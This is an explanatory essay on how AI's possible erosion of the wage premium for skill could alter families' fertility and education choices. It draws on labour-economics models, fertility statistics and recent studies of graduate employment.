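# How families might change childbearing and education if AI removed the wage reward for skill

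## The question and the concepts it uses

Family economists treat the number of children people have, and the schooling they pay for, as choices that respond to income and prices. Both choices depend in part on how much more a skilled worker earns than an unskilled one. Over the past century and a half, schooling has lengthened and families have shrunk in one country after another, and many economists attribute this partly to the rising value of skill in the labour market. Artificial intelligence could lower that value. If machines did most skilled work cheaply, employers would have little reason to pay extra for skill, and parents would lose one of their reasons for having few children and educating them for a long time. The question is what households would do then. Over several generations, their choices would change the size and skills of the population, and perhaps how much influence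 people who work for a living have over the division of income and power.

A hypothetical couple in the United States with a two-year-old daughter is deciding in late 2026 whether to have a second child and whether to start saving for university. Their daughter will turn eighteen in 2042. A child born in 2027 would turn eighteen in 2045, start work around 2049 after a four-year degree, and work until about 2090. Today's graduate salaries matter to the couple only as a clue to what skill will pay in the middle of the century, and AI has made them a worse clue than they were a generation ago. The couple can put their savings into a house or a pension if university turns out not to be worth the money, but they cannot wait until the 2040s to decide whether to have a second child. So the first effects of AI on births may well come from what people in their twenties and thirties believe about future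 wages.

### What a year of schooling is worth

Human capital is the economist's term for the knowledge, skills and health that make a person productive. People acquire it rather as a firm acquires a machine, by giving something up now (fees, and the wages a student could have earned) in exchange for higher earnings later. The return to schooling is the percentage rise in earnings that one more year of education brings. Economists usually write it with an equation that bears the name of Jacob Mincer, the American labour economist who made it standard in the 1970s. In its simplest form it is

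ln(wage) = a + ρ × years of schooling

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *a* sets the pay of someone with no schooling, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the return. Because of the logarithm, each year of schooling multiplies pay instead of adding a fixed sum. With ρ = 0.08, one more year multiplies pay by e^0.08, or 1.083, a rise of a little over 8%. Four more years multiply it by e^0.32, or 1.377.

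Suppose a worker who left school after twelve years earns $40,000. The equation gives pay of about $43,300 after thirteen years of schooling and $55,100 after sixteen. The 38% gap between pay after sixteen years and pay after twelve is the college premium in this example. The college premium is one case of the skill premium, the percentage by which skilled workers' pay exceeds unskilled workers' pay. The table repeats this calculation for lower values of ρ. Its last column compares forty years of graduate pay with forty-four years of pay for someone who started work at eighteen, ignoring fees, taxes, pay rises and interest.

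| ρ | Pay after 12 years | Pay after 16 years | College premium | Career gain from university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | $40,000 | $55,100 | 38% | +$443,000 |
| 0.04 | $40,000 | $46,900 | 17% | +$118,000 |
| 0.02 | $40,000 | $43,300 | 8% | −$27,000 |
| 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 0% | −$160,000 |

On these assumptions, a degree stops paying for itself when ρ falls to about 0.024. The threshold is above zero because the student gives up four years of wages to get the degree. Discounting future pay at 3% a year, as the couple should if their savings could earn that much, raises the threshold to about 0.042, and fees raise it further. AI might therefore remove the financial case for university just by halving the skill premium.

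The 0.08 is a round number for illustration. The equation also leaves out work experience, which fuller versions include. Estimating ρ by comparing people with more and less schooling can mislead, because those who stay in school longer might have earned more anyway. The equation is useful here mainly because it separates a fall in ρ, which shrinks the percentage pay gap between educated and uneducated workers, from a fall in *a*, which lowers everyone's pay but leaves that gap unchanged. AI could cause either or both, and the couple would have reason to react differently to each.

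### How pay enters the decision to have children

The opportunity cost of children is the earnings parents give up to spend time raising them. If one partner would leave a $60,000 job for a year to look after a second child, the opportunity cost of that child is $60,000, on top of whatever the couple spend on the child.

For this reason a pay rise has two opposing effects on whether the couple have another child. The income effect is that they are richer and can afford one more easily. The substitution effect is that every hour away from work now costs them more in lost pay, so a child becomes more expensive relative to other things they might want. Evidence on the two effects comes partly from comparing how births respond to men's and women's pay. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Fertility*, a survey of the field, report that births usually go up when men's incomes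 rise for some outside reason and other things stay equal. Where mothers do most of the childcare, a father's raise has close to a pure income effect. A mother's raise has both effects, and in the standard models the substitution effect is larger, so births fall.

Losing pay has the reverse effects, and the result is just as ambiguous. Sarah Harris, a Vermont mother interviewed for NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026), lost her job four months after her daughter was born. Her opportunity cost, in the narrow sense, fell. But she also described financial uncertainty and said the expense of raising a child had convinced her that one was enough.

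A collapse in the reward for skill would affect the couple in three ways. Schooling would add less to their children's future wages, so the couple might spend less on it, making a second child cheaper to raise. If their own salaries depended on skill, they would also give up less pay when they took time off work to care for children, but their income would fall unless something replaced the lost wages. The first two changes favour a larger family and the third a smaller one, so the direction of the total effect depends on how large each change is.

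### Why economists connect family size with the value of skill

Economists first proposed the connection to explain why people had fewer children as incomes rose. Across the eleven industrial countries that Doepke and colleagues chart, women had between four and five children on average through most of the nineteenth century. Rates dropped quickly around 1900, recovered for a while after the Second World War, and were between 1.4 and 2.1 by the end of the twentieth century. Richer families had fewer children than poorer ones, and richer countries had lower birth rates than poor ones. In 1970 almost all countries with an income per head below $1,000 had rates above five, while most of those above $20,000 had rates below three. People who get richer usually buy more of everything, so economics seemed poorly suited to explaining birth rates.

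In 1960 the economist Gary Becker proposed that parents choose both how many children to have and how much to spend on each. He called the second choice child "quality", a term that covers anything from an extra bedroom to a university degree. In 1973 Becker and H. Gregg Lewis turned the idea into a formal model of what economists now call the quantity–quality trade-off, the choice between having more children and spending more on each child.

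A family's education bill equals the number of children times the spending on each. If a couple plan to spend $30,000 on each child's education, a second child adds $30,000 to the bill; if they plan to spend $150,000, it adds $150,000. With two children, every extra $1,000 of schooling per child costs the family $2,000. When the return to schooling rises, a year of education adds more to a child's future earnings, so parents want more of it for each child. Each child then costs more, and they have fewer. In the version that Doepke and colleagues present, a general rise in wages, with teachers' pay rising in step with parents' pay, changes neither schooling nor births, while a rise in the return to education increases schooling and reduces births.

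If the argument holds in both directions, removing the wage return to skill should lead parents to spend less on schooling and have more children. That is a reasonable first guess about AI, but it extrapolates from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and there are good reasons to doubt how far it applies.

The baby boom does not fit a pure quantity–quality account, because births rose in many rich countries after the Second World War while schooling continued to lengthen. The old patterns have also faded. Doepke and colleagues cite recent work arguing that the trade-off is no longer detectable in high-income countries, where the link between income and births is now largely flat and sometimes positive. One reason they give is that child labour has gone, so a family no longer gives up a child's wages by sending the child to school. Other reasons are that much education now takes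 place after childhood, and that nurseries, nannies and fathers have taken over some of the care that once cost mothers their earnings. In their view, the trade-offs still exist but no longer account for most of the variation in births among rich countries.

There is also no shortage of rival explanations for the long decline. Hannusch and Yum (2026), in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice*, go through the main ones:

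- Women's wages rose, and with them the cost of time spent on children.
- More children survived, so parents needed fewer births to reach the family they wanted. This accounts for fewer births but not, in the simple model, for fewer surviving children.
- Public pensions replaced the support that grown children used to give their parents in old age.
- Contraception improved.

Researchers offer other explanations for the very low fertility rates of recent decades. Hannusch and Yum discuss disagreement between spouses, the spread of intensive parenting, inflexible jobs and later childbearing, while Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, put most weight on parenthood having become less central to adult life. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), use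 data on 236 countries since 1950. They find that the recent fall has come mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, and that none of the commonly cited mechanisms can account for this pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none.

These disputes matter for predicting how AI would affect births. If the rising wage reward for skill caused most of the decline in births, removing that reward could reverse much of the decline. If it caused only a tenth, parents might stop saving for university but still have only one child.

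### Measuring births, and where they stand

The usual yearly measure of childbearing is the total fertility rate, the number of births a woman would have over her life if she had children at that year's birth rate at each age. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a rich country's population steady, leaving migration aside. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), the official provisional count for the US in 2025, gives birth rates for eight age groups, from 0.1 per 1,000 girls aged 10–14 to 96.2 per 1,000 women aged 30–34. The eight rates add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each group, so multiplying the sum by five gives 1,574 births per 1,000 women, or 1.57 each. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, calculated the same figure, a record low, from the same data.

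Japan's rate is lower, at 1.14 in 2025, also a record low (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan 2025 Births Hit Record Low of 671,000*). South Korea's is lower still but rising. It was 0.75 in 2024 and, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), 0.8 in 2025. It reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*), and the full-year rate should be about the same if the rise continues. South Korea's statistics ministry credits more marriages, more positive attitudes to having children and a larger population in their thirties, though the last factor raises the number of births more than the rate.

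Fertility in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged 1.40 children per woman in 2024, down from 2.84 in 1970 (OECD, *SF2.1. Fertility rates*, 2026). Israel was the only member above the replacement rate, at 2.87. In nearly every rich country, any rise in births caused by AI would therefore start from a level at which the population eventually shrinks without immigration.

Completed fertility instead measures the average number of children that women born in the same years have had by the end of childbearing. American women born in 1975 finished with more than 2.1 children each, on the OECD's figures, far above the current yearly rate of 1.57. Some of that gap may be due to women putting off having children, which lowers the yearly rate even if they all have just as many in the end. Between 2024 and 2025 the American birth rate fell from 55.8 to 52.2 per 1,000 among women aged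 20–24 and rose from 93.7 to 96.2 among those aged 30–34. Nobody will know for certain until about 2050 whether today's 22-year-olds will catch up. But *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) finds that completed fertility has not rebounded where it has fallen low, and that policies to encourage births can move the yearly figures considerably without much changing how many children women have over their lives.

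The same confusion could arise with AI. If many couples like the one above waited three years for the job market to become clearer before having a second child, the total fertility rate would fall at once and recover later, and completed fertility might hardly change. If they gave up on the second child altogether, the first year's statistics would look the same.

### The order of work

The analysis starts with which wages fall, by how much, and who receives the income that used to go to skilled workers, because parents with no salary and no other income face a different choice from parents living on dividends or public payments. Given the wages, a model of the parents' choice shows whether schooling and births should rise or fall, but not by how much. The amounts have to be estimated from past cases in which schooling paid less or family incomes changed. Projecting those estimates over several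 generations gives a range for the number of people and the skills they hold. Bargaining power comes last because it depends on all of these results. It is the ability to obtain a larger share of income or more political influence because others lose something if one withdraws cooperation. How much they would lose depends on what people can still do and how well machines can do it instead.

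## Deciding which wages fall and who receives the income

AI could remove the wage reward for skill in several ways, and they would leave families in very different positions. Three cases cover the main possibilities:

- Case A: skilled pay falls to the unskilled level, and the unskilled level holds.
- Case B: nearly all wages fall, and the owners of capital keep the gains.
- Case C: nearly all wages fall, and governments share out the gains as transfers.

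The table applies them to the earlier example of the graduate and the worker who left school at eighteen. The $10,000 wage and the $50,000 transfer are invented, and the households own no capital.

| | Graduate's pay | School-leaver's pay | Transfer per adult | Income of two graduates | Income of two school-leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $55,100 | $40,000 | $0 | $110,200 | $80,000 |
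| Case A | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Case B | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Case C | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

A degree adds nothing to pay in any of the three cases. A parent who takes a year off work gives up $40,000 in Case A but only $10,000 in Cases B and C. Although wages are the same in Cases B and C, the couple's income differs by $100,000.

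Cases B and C would weaken the financial argument for university even if the premium remained. If graduates still earned 38% more than school-leavers, but school-leavers earned $10,000, a degree would add about $111,000 to career earnings before fees, instead of $443,000. In Case A, the $15,100 a year that each graduate loses goes to AI companies, to employers, or to customers through lower prices for legal advice and software. If it goes to customers, the unskilled wage buys more than before.

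### What sets relative pay

Labour economists often explain the skill premium as a race between education and technology. New technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, schools and universities raise the supply, and the premium grows when demand grows faster. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, uses this framework to explain why American wage inequality rose after 1980: computers increased the demand for graduates just as growth in their numbers slowed. The usual formula is

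w_s/w_u = A × (S/U)^(−1/σ)

Here w_s and w_u are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, and S and U are the numbers of each. A measures how strongly employers want skilled work relative to unskilled work, and is unrelated to Case A. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If σ is 2, employers cut the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers by about 2% when the relative pay of skilled workers rises by 1%.

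Suppose graduates earn 78% more than other workers, so their relative pay is 1.78, and the number of graduates per non-graduate doubles. With σ = 2, relative pay is multiplied by 2^(−1/2), or 0.71, and the premium drops to 26%. With σ = 4, the premium drops only to 50%, because employers can more easily use the extra graduates for work that others used to do.

Now suppose AI does skilled work as well as a graduate, so employers choose between them only on price. AI adds the equivalent of M skilled workers, and S/U in the formula becomes (S + M)/U. Starting from a premium of 78%, with σ = 2 and A unchanged, the premium disappears once S + M reaches 1.78², or about 3.2, times the original S. AI would have to supply a little over twice as much skilled work as all existing graduates do. That is a lot of work, but computer capacity can grow much faster than the number of graduates.

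Considering the cost of AI gives the same result. If AI can do a graduate's annual work for $45,000, graduates' pay falls from $55,100 to $45,000 because employers have no reason to pay more. If the cost then falls to $20,000, graduates move into unskilled jobs that pay $40,000, so their pay falls only to the unskilled level.

The unskilled wage is less certain to hold. Cheap skilled work makes some other workers more valuable. For example, a building firm that spends less on design and paperwork can take on more projects and will need more bricklayers. But graduates who have lost their old jobs will compete for the same work and push pay down. Case A requires these two effects to roughly cancel out and robots to remain expensive. Once a robot can lay bricks for $10,000 a year, that cost caps bricklayers' pay too, and Case A turns into Case B or C.

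### Wages when machines can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, or "compute". Compute keeps growing in his model, but at any moment there is only so much of it. A person who does a job therefore frees some compute for another use, and an employer will pay up to the value of what the person frees. For work that both people and machines do,

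wage = price of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the worker's job

If each unit of compute costs $20, to use illustrative numbers, an accountant whose yearly work takes 1,000 units to copy earns $20,000, and a nurse whose yearly work takes 3,000 units earns $60,000. Wages stay above zero as long as compute has a price. But the skill premium now depends on how much compute it takes to copy each kind of work. Long schooling raises pay only if it prepares people for work that is expensive to copy, so a doctor might still earn a high wage or might earn less than a hairdresser.

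Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Energy production and science are likely bottleneck work, while hospitality and live performance are likely supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but it pays less than the compute needed to automate it would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

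The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, then falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. At the upper estimate, ten billion brains would perform 10^28, a negligible fraction of that total.

Total wages do not fall in this model, however. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole must earn at least as much as they used to. But people whose skills were scarce because no machine had them can still lose heavily, and their pay may drop suddenly when AI can do the last of their tasks. The argument about total wages assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, workers in the zone have to outbid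 the AGI economy for it, and Restrepo accepts that total wages could then fall.

Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) is more pessimistic about wages than Restrepo. It models output after AGI as Y = A F(K, L + M), where A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is human labour and M is machines that can do anything a person can. Because L and M are added together, another worker adds no more output than another machine, and the value of both falls as machines accumulate. One reason for the difference from Restrepo is that people and machines compete for the same buildings and equipment.

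Korinek also summarises four simulations he ran with Donghyun Suh. In the first, AI can do every task within twenty years. Wages rise initially but collapse before automation is complete, and output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. In the second, full automation takes five years and wages begin to collapse in the third year. In the third, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but never all of them, and wages collapse, then recover as capital builds up around the remaining work. In the fourth, automation is slow enough for wages to keep growing. So even economists who take AGI seriously do not all predict Cases B and C, and a family could live through a wage collapse that lasted only part of a working life.

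Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so specialisation and trade between humans and machines will be worthwhile. Korinek agrees but points out that this does not guarantee a good wage. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some tasks, but they lost most of their economic value because of engines.

Korinek argues that AGI would make obsolete many of the skills employers now pay for. Parents bought more and more higher education in the twentieth century because it promised prosperity, so he expects universities to lose much of their demand. Degrees would also become less useful to employers for identifying good workers, though they might still carry social status. He expects basic schooling to suffer less because it has other purposes, and he thinks education would still be valuable for preparing people to be citizens.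 Some paid work, such as that of judges, therapists, athletes and clergy, would survive because the law requires a person or customers want one. Schooling could still raise pay in those jobs, but for fewer people.

### Who receives the income

The technology does not determine whether Case B or Case C follows a collapse in wages. Korinek and Restrepo both expect most of the income to go to the owners of computing power and other capital if governments leave its distribution to the market. Restrepo mentions two alternatives, paying a universal income from the gains and treating computing power as a public resource, like land, whose returns belong to everyone.

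There would be enough money for Case C. At 18% growth, output doubles in just over four years, and paying every worker's full former wage would then take less than half of it. The obstacles are political and administrative. Korinek notes that existing social insurance mostly depends on having worked, since people receive pensions after decades of employment and unemployment benefits after losing a job. A child born in 2027 who never found steady work would qualify for little. He also notes that no institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale. The same AI could therefore lead to Case C in a country that taxes large AI companies and Case B in a country without any.

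### Why the reward for skill might survive

AI might instead make skilled people more valuable. *The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (Hidalgo Pérez, 2026) models how much a worker benefits from AI as depending on the worker's own human capital. In its simulations, the wage ratio used to measure inequality rises from 1.33 to 2.12 within a decade. Job advertisements provide some support for this. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) finds that by the end of 2025, American vacancies asking for AI skills offered almost 30% higher pay than comparable vacancies that did not.

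Such vacancies were only about 3.5% of the total, and the advantage may not last. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) finds that new technologies need highly skilled workers at first and fewer of them as the technologies age. If AI follows this pattern, knowing how to use it will become an ordinary skill. But the skill premium could stay high if new technologies kept arriving quickly enough.

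AI could also narrow the gap by helping less skilled workers most. Korinek cites early studies in which language models helped inexperienced and less skilled workers more than they helped experts. In the wage equation from the previous section, *a* would rise while ρ fell. Parents would have less reason to pay for a degree, as in Case A, but school-leavers would be better off and graduates might lose nothing. Korinek sees these results as the start of a general fall in the value of skill, because a tool that brings a novice close to an expert's level may later do the work without either of them.

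### The college premium today

Median pay for full-time workers aged 25 and over is $1,768 a week with a bachelor's degree or more and $994 with only a high-school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment* (2026). This 78% gap is much larger than the 38% in the worked example, partly because the graduates include doctors, lawyers and others with further degrees. The two groups' pay also overlaps considerably, with a quarter of the graduates earning less than $1,212 a week and a quarter of those with only a diploma earning more than $1,439.

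The college wage premium had stopped growing long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, an article for the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, puts it at 39% in 1980, 79% in 2000 and slightly less than that in 2023. She cites research at the San Francisco Federal Reserve which found that σ had risen, meaning that since about 2000 employers have become more willing to hire people without degrees when graduates get expensive. In Britain, Boero, Nathwani and colleagues (2025), in *The college wage premium in the UK*, estimate that the premium at ages 25–26 fell from 18% for people born in 1970 to 8% for those born in 1990, who reached that age around 2016.

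The wage premium for graduates in the United States seems to have shrunk since 2022. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín report that the gap in log wages between graduates and everyone else fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, which means the premium fell from 87% to 78%. They attribute this to weaker demand for graduates (a fall in A in the formula), and say this is the first time demand has fallen for several years running since their data begin in 1914. According to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree Shrinks* (2026), graduates' hourly pay after inflation fell by about 2% over the period, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3%. These changes are in the direction of Case A, but at the same pace the premium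 would take another 45 years to disappear.

AI appears to explain a little over a quarter of the fall. The researchers use a score from 0 to 1 for how far a language model could speed up each occupation's tasks, and they estimate that by 2026 moving from 0 to 1 was associated with a drop of 0.086 in log pay. The average graduate's occupation scores 0.473 and the average non-graduate's 0.302. Multiplying the difference, 0.171, by 0.086 gives 0.015, compared with a total fall of 0.051. The researchers call their result noncausal, and Marginal Revolution's own comment is that AI is not driving the change.

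*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) looks for the effect within occupations, comparing workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed quarter, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the most exposed occupations, a year of schooling used to raise pay by 7.5 log points (ρ = 0.075), and that return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed group. Six falls of that size would bring ρ down to 0.042, the break-even level given earlier for a 3% interest rate. The estimate excludes any loss from graduates failing to get into these occupations.

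### Jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that some of them are failing to get in comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in 2025 and updated in August 2026. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They match job titles to occupations, sort the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, and compare the number of workers in each group with the number in November 2022.

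Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%. Firms cut back mostly by hiring fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment has been flat or rising in occupations where they mainly use it as an aid.

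Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. The adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic and fell back before ChatGPT appeared. By November 2022 they were roughly at their 2018–2019 level relative to other jobs, and they have since dropped about 17 points below it, so the end of the boom cannot be the whole explanation.

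Other studies differ on how far the damage extends. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, scored each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates usually take. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates of the most exposed majors, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The two results are compatible, since a computer science graduate who takes a shop job loses much of the value of the degree without being unemployed.

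*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that 37% of workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI have no bachelor's degree, many of them in office support. It also finds that the fall in employment in these occupations has hit young workers without degrees. These job losses do not reduce the college premium and might increase it.

### Fewer first jobs and lower lifetime pay

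A shortage of entry-level jobs would cost a graduate much less than a lower lifetime premium. A graduate who spent two years in a $40,000 job before finding graduate work would lose about $30,000, or 7% of the career gain in the earlier example. Halving ρ for the whole career would cost the graduate $325,000.

A bad start can do lasting harm, however. Liu and Wu (2026) studied Americans born between 1933 and 1977 and found that differences in earnings between generations appeared when people entered the labour market and persisted throughout their careers. If a poor first job left a graduate's pay 5% lower for forty years, the cost would be about $110,000. Levy Yeyati and colleagues give a reason to expect such losses to grow. In exposed occupations, an extra year of experience has become more valuable for people with about three years behind them and less valuable for those with twenty-five,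 while early experience is getting harder to obtain.

Pay data suggest that the trouble extends beyond people who cannot find a first job. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, study industries such as finance, information and professional services. They compare jobs among the most exposed to AI with jobs among the least exposed, and find that by 2026 starting pay in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 7.5% for junior positions and about 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior ones. Older people in junior positions also lost pay. These results conflict with the payroll study, which found a large difference in employment but little difference in base pay. Azar and colleagues find no detectable change in employment. ADP's base pay excludes bonuses and shares, but that is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

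Azar and colleagues also find that workers in exposed jobs have become 29% less likely to move directly to another employer. This could matter more for lifetime pay than the lower starting salaries. The Bulwark's *Yes, College Is Still a Good Investment* describes work by the economist David Deming, who found that the college premium grows substantially with age and linked that growth to the number and variety of jobs people have held. Graduates who change jobs less often may therefore miss some of the later pay rises that make a degree worth its cost.

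McKay quotes a Cleveland Federal Reserve estimate that graduates will still earn 76% more than less educated workers in 2042, when the daughter of the couple in the earlier example could start university. If AI cannot do senior professional work by the time she graduates, firms that trained few juniors in the 2020s and 2030s may be short of experienced staff, and the graduate wage premium could hold or recover. If AI can do that work, its cost will cap senior pay as well, and a good first job will not protect her.

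## Modelling how parents choose the number of children and their schooling

A couple in Case A, B or C would face several changes at once, some encouraging them to have another child and some not. Economists add up such effects with a model of the parents' choice. The model below simplifies one that de la Croix and Doepke used in *Inequality and Growth* (2003) to explain why unequal countries tend to grow more slowly. In their account, poorer parents have more children and buy less schooling for each, so a more unequal country raises more of its children with little education. *Economic dynamics with differential fertility* (2025) builds on this framework, with parents who care about their children's total future income.

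### What parents choose

Each adult chooses how much to consume (c), how many children to have (n) and how much to spend on each child's schooling (e). Because n counts children per adult, a couple has 2n. The unit of money is what one adult could earn today by working full time for a whole career, so the wage, w, starts at 1. The adult maximises

ln c + γ ln(n × h), with h = (θ + e)^η

Here h is each child's skill and γ (gamma) is the weight parents put on their children relative to their own consumption. The logarithm means that going from one child to two adds as much satisfaction as going from two to four. θ (theta) is what a child learns without paid schooling.

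η (eta) is the return to schooling in this model. A 1% rise in θ + e raises the child's skill, and so the child's future pay, by η%. In a manuscript version of their paper, de la Croix and Doepke (2002) link it to the return per year of schooling, the earlier ρ, by assuming that an extra year raises spending on schooling by 20%. On that assumption, the η of 0.6 used below corresponds to a return of about 11% a year, and an η of 0.3 to about 5%.

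The adult's budget is

c + n(e + g) = w(1 − φn) + T

φ (phi) is the fraction of a career that each child takes up, g is the cost of a child's food, housing and other goods, and T is income that does not depend on work, such as a public transfer. Moving the lost earnings to the left-hand side gives

c + n(φw + g + e) = w + T

The right-hand side is the adult's full income, which is what they would have if they took no time off for children. The bracket on the left is the full price of a child, which is the sum of lost earnings, goods and schooling.

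### Solving the model

At the best choice, parents cannot gain by moving a little money from one use to another. For own consumption and the number of children, this requires n(φw + g + e) = γc, so parents spend γ times as much on children as on themselves. Substituting this into the budget gives

n = κ(w + T)/(φw + g + e), with κ = γ/(1 + γ)

κ (kappa) is the share of full income that goes on children, counting lost earnings.

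Schooling follows from a similar comparison. Because n and h enter as a product, a 1% rise in each child's skill is worth as much to the parents as 1% more children. One more unit of schooling raises skill by the proportion η/(θ + e). It also raises the price of a child by the proportion 1/(φw + g + e), which reduces the number of children they can afford by the same proportion. Parents add schooling until the two are equal:

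η/(θ + e) = 1/(φw + g + e)

Rearranging gives

e = [η(φw + g) − θ]/(1 − η)

If the formula gives a negative number, parents buy no schooling. The formula also implies that parents spend more on schooling when raising a child takes more of other resources, such as time and housing, because improving a child's skill is then a better use of resources than having another child.

### What the three cases give

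This example uses the illustrative values φ = 0.075, g = 0.05, θ = 0.01 and κ = 0.23. The value of φ comes from de la Croix and Doepke, who assume that a child takes 15% of its parents' time for half of a thirty-year adult life. With η = 0.6, these values give 1.6 births per couple, close to the current American rate.

| | η | w | T | g | Schooling per child (e) | Full price of a child | Children per couple |
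|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1625 | 0.2875 | 1.6 |
| Return to schooling halves | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.164 | 2.8 |
| Case A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.125 | 3.7 |
| Case B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0575 | 0.8 |
| Case C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0575 | 8.0 |
| Case B with cheaper goods | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0125 | 3.7 |

In the first row, lost earnings and goods come to 0.125 per child. Schooling is therefore (0.6 × 0.125 − 0.01)/0.4 = 0.1625, more than half of a child's full price of 0.2875. Dividing 0.23 by this full price gives 0.8 children per adult.

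Halving η, the return to schooling, cuts spending on schooling per child by about three-quarters. Each child then costs 43% less, and since parents still devote 23% of their income to children, they have 75% more children. They stop paying for schooling once η falls to 0.08, when the return is still positive.

Case A removes the rest of the wage reward for skill. Parents then buy no schooling and spend only time and goods on each child, and births rise to 3.7 per couple among those whose own pay holds. Two graduates whose pay fell from $55,100 to $40,000 would have 3.2 children, because their lower income offsets part of the increase.

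In Case B the wage falls by nine-tenths, more than in the earlier dollar example. If the price of a child stayed at its Case A level, births would also fall by nine-tenths, from 3.7 to about 0.4. But parents now lose only a tenth as much pay for each hour away from work, and this substitution effect brings births back up to 0.8. The effect is no larger because g, the cost of the goods a child needs, stays the same while the wage falls. Those goods now cost 50% of one adult's career earnings, up from 5%.

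If the price of those goods also falls tenfold, births return to 3.7, because the ratio of each price to the wage is the same as in Case A. A fall of just under 60% would keep births at today's 1.6. The result in Case B therefore depends heavily on whether AI lowers the price of what children need as fast as it lowers wages. It might do so for clothes and medical advice, but not for a home with an extra bedroom in a crowded city, where land is scarce.

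Parents in Case C have the same full income as in Case A, but their time costs a tenth as much, so only the substitution effect remains, and the model gives eight children per couple. A much smaller transfer would prevent a fall in births. With T = 0.1, a ninth of the amount in the table, couples would have 1.6 children, although their full income would be a fifth of today's.

Transfers would also weaken the case for schooling if some skill premium survived. In the dollar example of Case C, a degree that raised a child's future pay by 38% would raise the child's total income, including the transfer, by only about 6%. Parents who cared about their children's total income would pay much less for a 6% rise than for a 38% rise.

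### Why the sizes need testing

The model assumes that parents always spend 23% of their full income on children, so any money they save on schooling goes into having more children. Its figure of eight children per couple is not a forecast, because real parents could instead spend the savings on a larger house, work fewer hours, or keep paying for education because they value it for itself. In Case A, births would stay at 1.6 if parents put all the savings into their own consumption, and the model's figure of 3.7 assumes they put none of the savings into it.

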